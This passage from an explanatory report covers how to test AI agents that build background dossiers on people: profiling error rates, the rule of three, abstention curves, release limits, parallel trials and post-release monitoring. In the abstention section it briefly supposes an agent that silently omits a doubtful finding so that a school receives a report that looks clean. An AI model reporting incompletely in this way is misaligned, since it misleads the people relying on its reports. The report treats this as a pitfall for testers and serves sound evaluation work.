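*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of how much privacy people lose to such agents. The researchers first profiled 30 consenting computer scientists, starting from a name and an employer. Among commercial research agents, the share of correct facts ranged from under 1% to 57%. The researchers' own agent reached 93% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and human experts reached 100%. But the agent found about 96 facts per person, compared with about 15 for the experts, so its profiles would have contained nearly seven wrong facts each.

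Chen and colleagues then profiled 30 volunteers from a wider range of backgrounds, who checked every item in their own profiles. The volunteers judged 92.33% of the facts correct. With about 68 facts per person, that leaves an average of five or six wrong facts in each profile. The study did not grade how harmful the errors were, so a wrong hobby would count the same as a criminal conviction that never happened.

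*AgentDoxx* (2026) measures whether agents can identify the person behind an anonymised interview. A first test on 1,250 real interviews produced 43 confirmed matches but no precise error rates, because nobody had published the true identities. The paper then uses 822 synthetic interviews based on people whose identities were known, so every answer can be checked. Dossier testers could borrow this method, but naming the wrong interviewee is a different error from falsely accusing someone of a crime.

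None of these studies measures wrongful accusations, and no published test appears to report how often an agent attributes a stranger's crime to a private person. Schools, regulators and people with common names would want to know that figure most.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in a share *p* of its dossiers. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* of them all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

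*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a tester checks n dossiers and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 dossiers without an error, the upper bound is 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 dossiers if none contains an error, about 4,700 if one does, and about 6,300 if two do.

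A small study that finds no harmful errors is only weak evidence that they are rare. If none of Lin and colleagues' ten profiles had contained a harmful error, the true rate could still have been as high as 26%. If a study of 30 volunteers found none, the rate could still be nearly 10%. These are upper limits rather than estimates, so an agent that passes 30 cases may rarely make harmful errors.

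The bound also assumes that the tester notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. If the tester misses half of all harmful errors, 3,000 apparently clean dossiers show only that the rate is below 1 in 500.

Repeated runs on one person cannot replace tests on new people. If an agent always gets the caretaker right, 3,000 dossiers on him don't show whether it would get a woman named Maria Garcia right. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count tests in incompatible ways. One reported repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted tasks that it had attempted up to 30 times each. Neither count can be used as the *n* in the formula. The paper adds that a reported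 0% may not mean zero errors if the developer gives neither the number of cases nor its rounding rule.

Testers can also mislead themselves by restarting the test after each failure. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 cases in a row. If its operator discards every failed test and starts a new one without improving the agent, the chance of at least one pass reaches 51% after 14 attempts. The operator should publish all its attempts or use a method that accounts for repeated checks.

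Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed such a method for a related question, the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. Turing's estimate, which Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays, can be used here too. If five types of failure, such as a mix-up between twins or an invented date of birth, each appear exactly once in 1,000 dossiers, the next dossier has about a 1 in 200 chance of revealing a new type. Li and colleagues' bound on this chance is designed to stay valid however often the tester looks at the results and whenever testing stops. They tried it on records of coding agents, but it could also help a dossier firm judge whether its list of known failures is nearly complete.

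Testing on harder cases can reduce the number of tests needed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result with no errors should change a tester's belief about the error rate. A run of 520 cases without an error favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

Suppose 1% of applicants share a name with someone who has a serious record, and that a careless agent would falsely accuse 30% of these applicants and a careful agent 1%. Ten tests on such applicants without a false accusation would be 32 times as likely with the careful agent as with the careless one. Getting equally strong evidence from randomly chosen applicants would take about 1,200 tests without a false accusation. But the ten tests cannot by themselves give the error rate in ordinary use, which also depends on how many applicants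 have such namesakes.

### Abstention curves

An agent can reduce its errors by declining doubtful cases, so its error rate is meaningful only alongside the share of cases it answers. Testers calculate both at each possible confidence threshold τ:

- share answered = cases with confidence of at least τ / all cases
- error rate = wrong answers among those cases / cases with confidence of at least τ

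Plotting one against the other gives an abstention curve, which researchers usually call a risk–coverage curve. The table shows two invented agents that decide whether records belong to a subject.

| Share of cases answered | Agent C, wrong answers | Agent D, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 4% |

Agent D is better when both agents must answer every question, but Agent C is better when they answer fewer than 90% of questions, because its confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A seller could make Agent D look better by comparing its 4% error rate when it answers 60% of questions with Agent C's 8% error rate when it answers all of them.

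*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares systems when they answer the same share of questions. According to the paper, an agent can lower its count of wrong answers by declining questions at random. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the agent withholds half of its answers at random, about 50 wrong answers remain, but they are still about 10% of the answers it gives.

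*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports error rates when systems answer 80% and 90% of questions. It also summarises the whole curve of error rate against share answered by the area under it, where lower is better. The area is convenient for ranking systems, but it would hide the point at which C overtakes D. A dossier buyer needs the error rate at the share of questions the agent will answer in use.

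The tester also has to decide what counts as an abstention. If an agent leaves out a doubtful burglary without saying so, the school receives what looks like a clean report. An omission should count as an abstention only if the agent tells the school that it could not decide, or asks for another identifier, as Kassis's tool does when a name is ambiguous.

### Setting a release limit

A release limit is the highest rate of harmful errors at which an operator will sell its dossiers. An operator can choose the limit by counting the people it would affect. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow 1,000 wrong dossiers among a million. First Advantage's confirmed rate of 1 in 262, which undercounts its errors, would produce about 3,800.

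The operator next runs the agent on labelled cases and picks the confidence threshold that accepts the most records while keeping errors under the limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets out this goal formally, and the higher threshold that worked for Han and colleagues followed a similar principle. The operator should then test the chosen threshold on fresh subjects, because it may have done well by chance on the cases used to pick it. Checking 3,000 dossiers at 15 minutes and $10 each would cost $30,000, which is little for a firm that sells a million reports.

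For long documents, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets a threshold for each claim and replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. This would work for dates, such as replacing "in 2014" with "in the 2010s". But doubtful accusations should be removed, because making them vaguer would be dangerous. "Has a criminal record" still accuses the caretaker and is harder to check than "convicted of burglary".

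The limit should also apply to each group of subjects. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops thresholds that control errors within each group. Suppose 3,000 clean cases include only 150 people with common names and little published about them. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% overall but 2% for that group. To show that the group's error rate is below 0.5%, the operator would need 600 clean cases from it.

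If an agent passes with rare names but fails with common ones, its vendor could sell it for rare names only, while people check the rest by hand. Applicants with common names, such as Maria Garcia, would then wait longer for their reports, and employers in a hurry might pass them over. Asking every applicant for more identifiers at the start would reduce the delay and the number of manual checks.

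### Trials beside human investigators

In a parallel trial, the agent and a human investigator each compile a dossier on the same applicant, but the customer receives only the human's version. The agent's mistakes therefore cannot keep anyone from getting a job, and the operator learns how the agent performs on real orders. A third person, who does not know who wrote which dossier, settles the differences by checking the court files.

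Checking only the differences would miss errors that both dossiers share, for instance when the court's file has merged two brothers' records. Suppose the dossiers agree for 4,800 of 5,000 applicants. If the firm checks a random 300 of those 4,800 and finds no harmful error, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the rate of harmful errors, so as many as 48 of the agreed dossiers could still contain one.

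The firm should also test the agent and the investigator together, because it will probably sell their combined work. Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians six cases each, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they chose. Access to AI improved their scores, but they often left out good suggestions from the model and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Investigators might instead accept too much from the agent, and only a trial with real reviewers would reveal this.

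Such a trial should record time as well as errors. Lin and colleagues' analyst took 4.2 hours per profile, while Chen and colleagues' experts took about 18 minutes and found far fewer facts than the agent. An employer who only needs to know whether an applicant has a conviction may be better served by a short, accurate report than by 96 facts, seven of them wrong.

### Errors after release

Testing has to continue after release because websites, models and customers' requests change. Dispute counts are a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose an operator sells 100,000 dossiers and 400 contain a harmful error. If a quarter of the affected people see their dossier and half of those dispute it, the operator receives 50 valid disputes, or 1 per 2,000 dossiers, when the true error rate is 1 in 250. If a chatbot never notifies the people it describes, its operator could receive no disputes however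 many errors the chatbot makes.

Disputes are a poor measure of how often dossiers contain errors, and drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Disputes can still reveal new kinds of error, such as an agent beginning to confuse fathers with sons, and each one can become a test case for the agent's next version.

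The operator can estimate the rate of harmful errors by checking a random sample of released dossiers, whether or not anyone has complained about them. At the true rate in this example, a sample of 3,000 should include about 12 dossiers with harmful errors. The operator would have to correct those dossiers and notify their recipients, and it could compare the estimated rate with its release limit to decide whether to keep selling.
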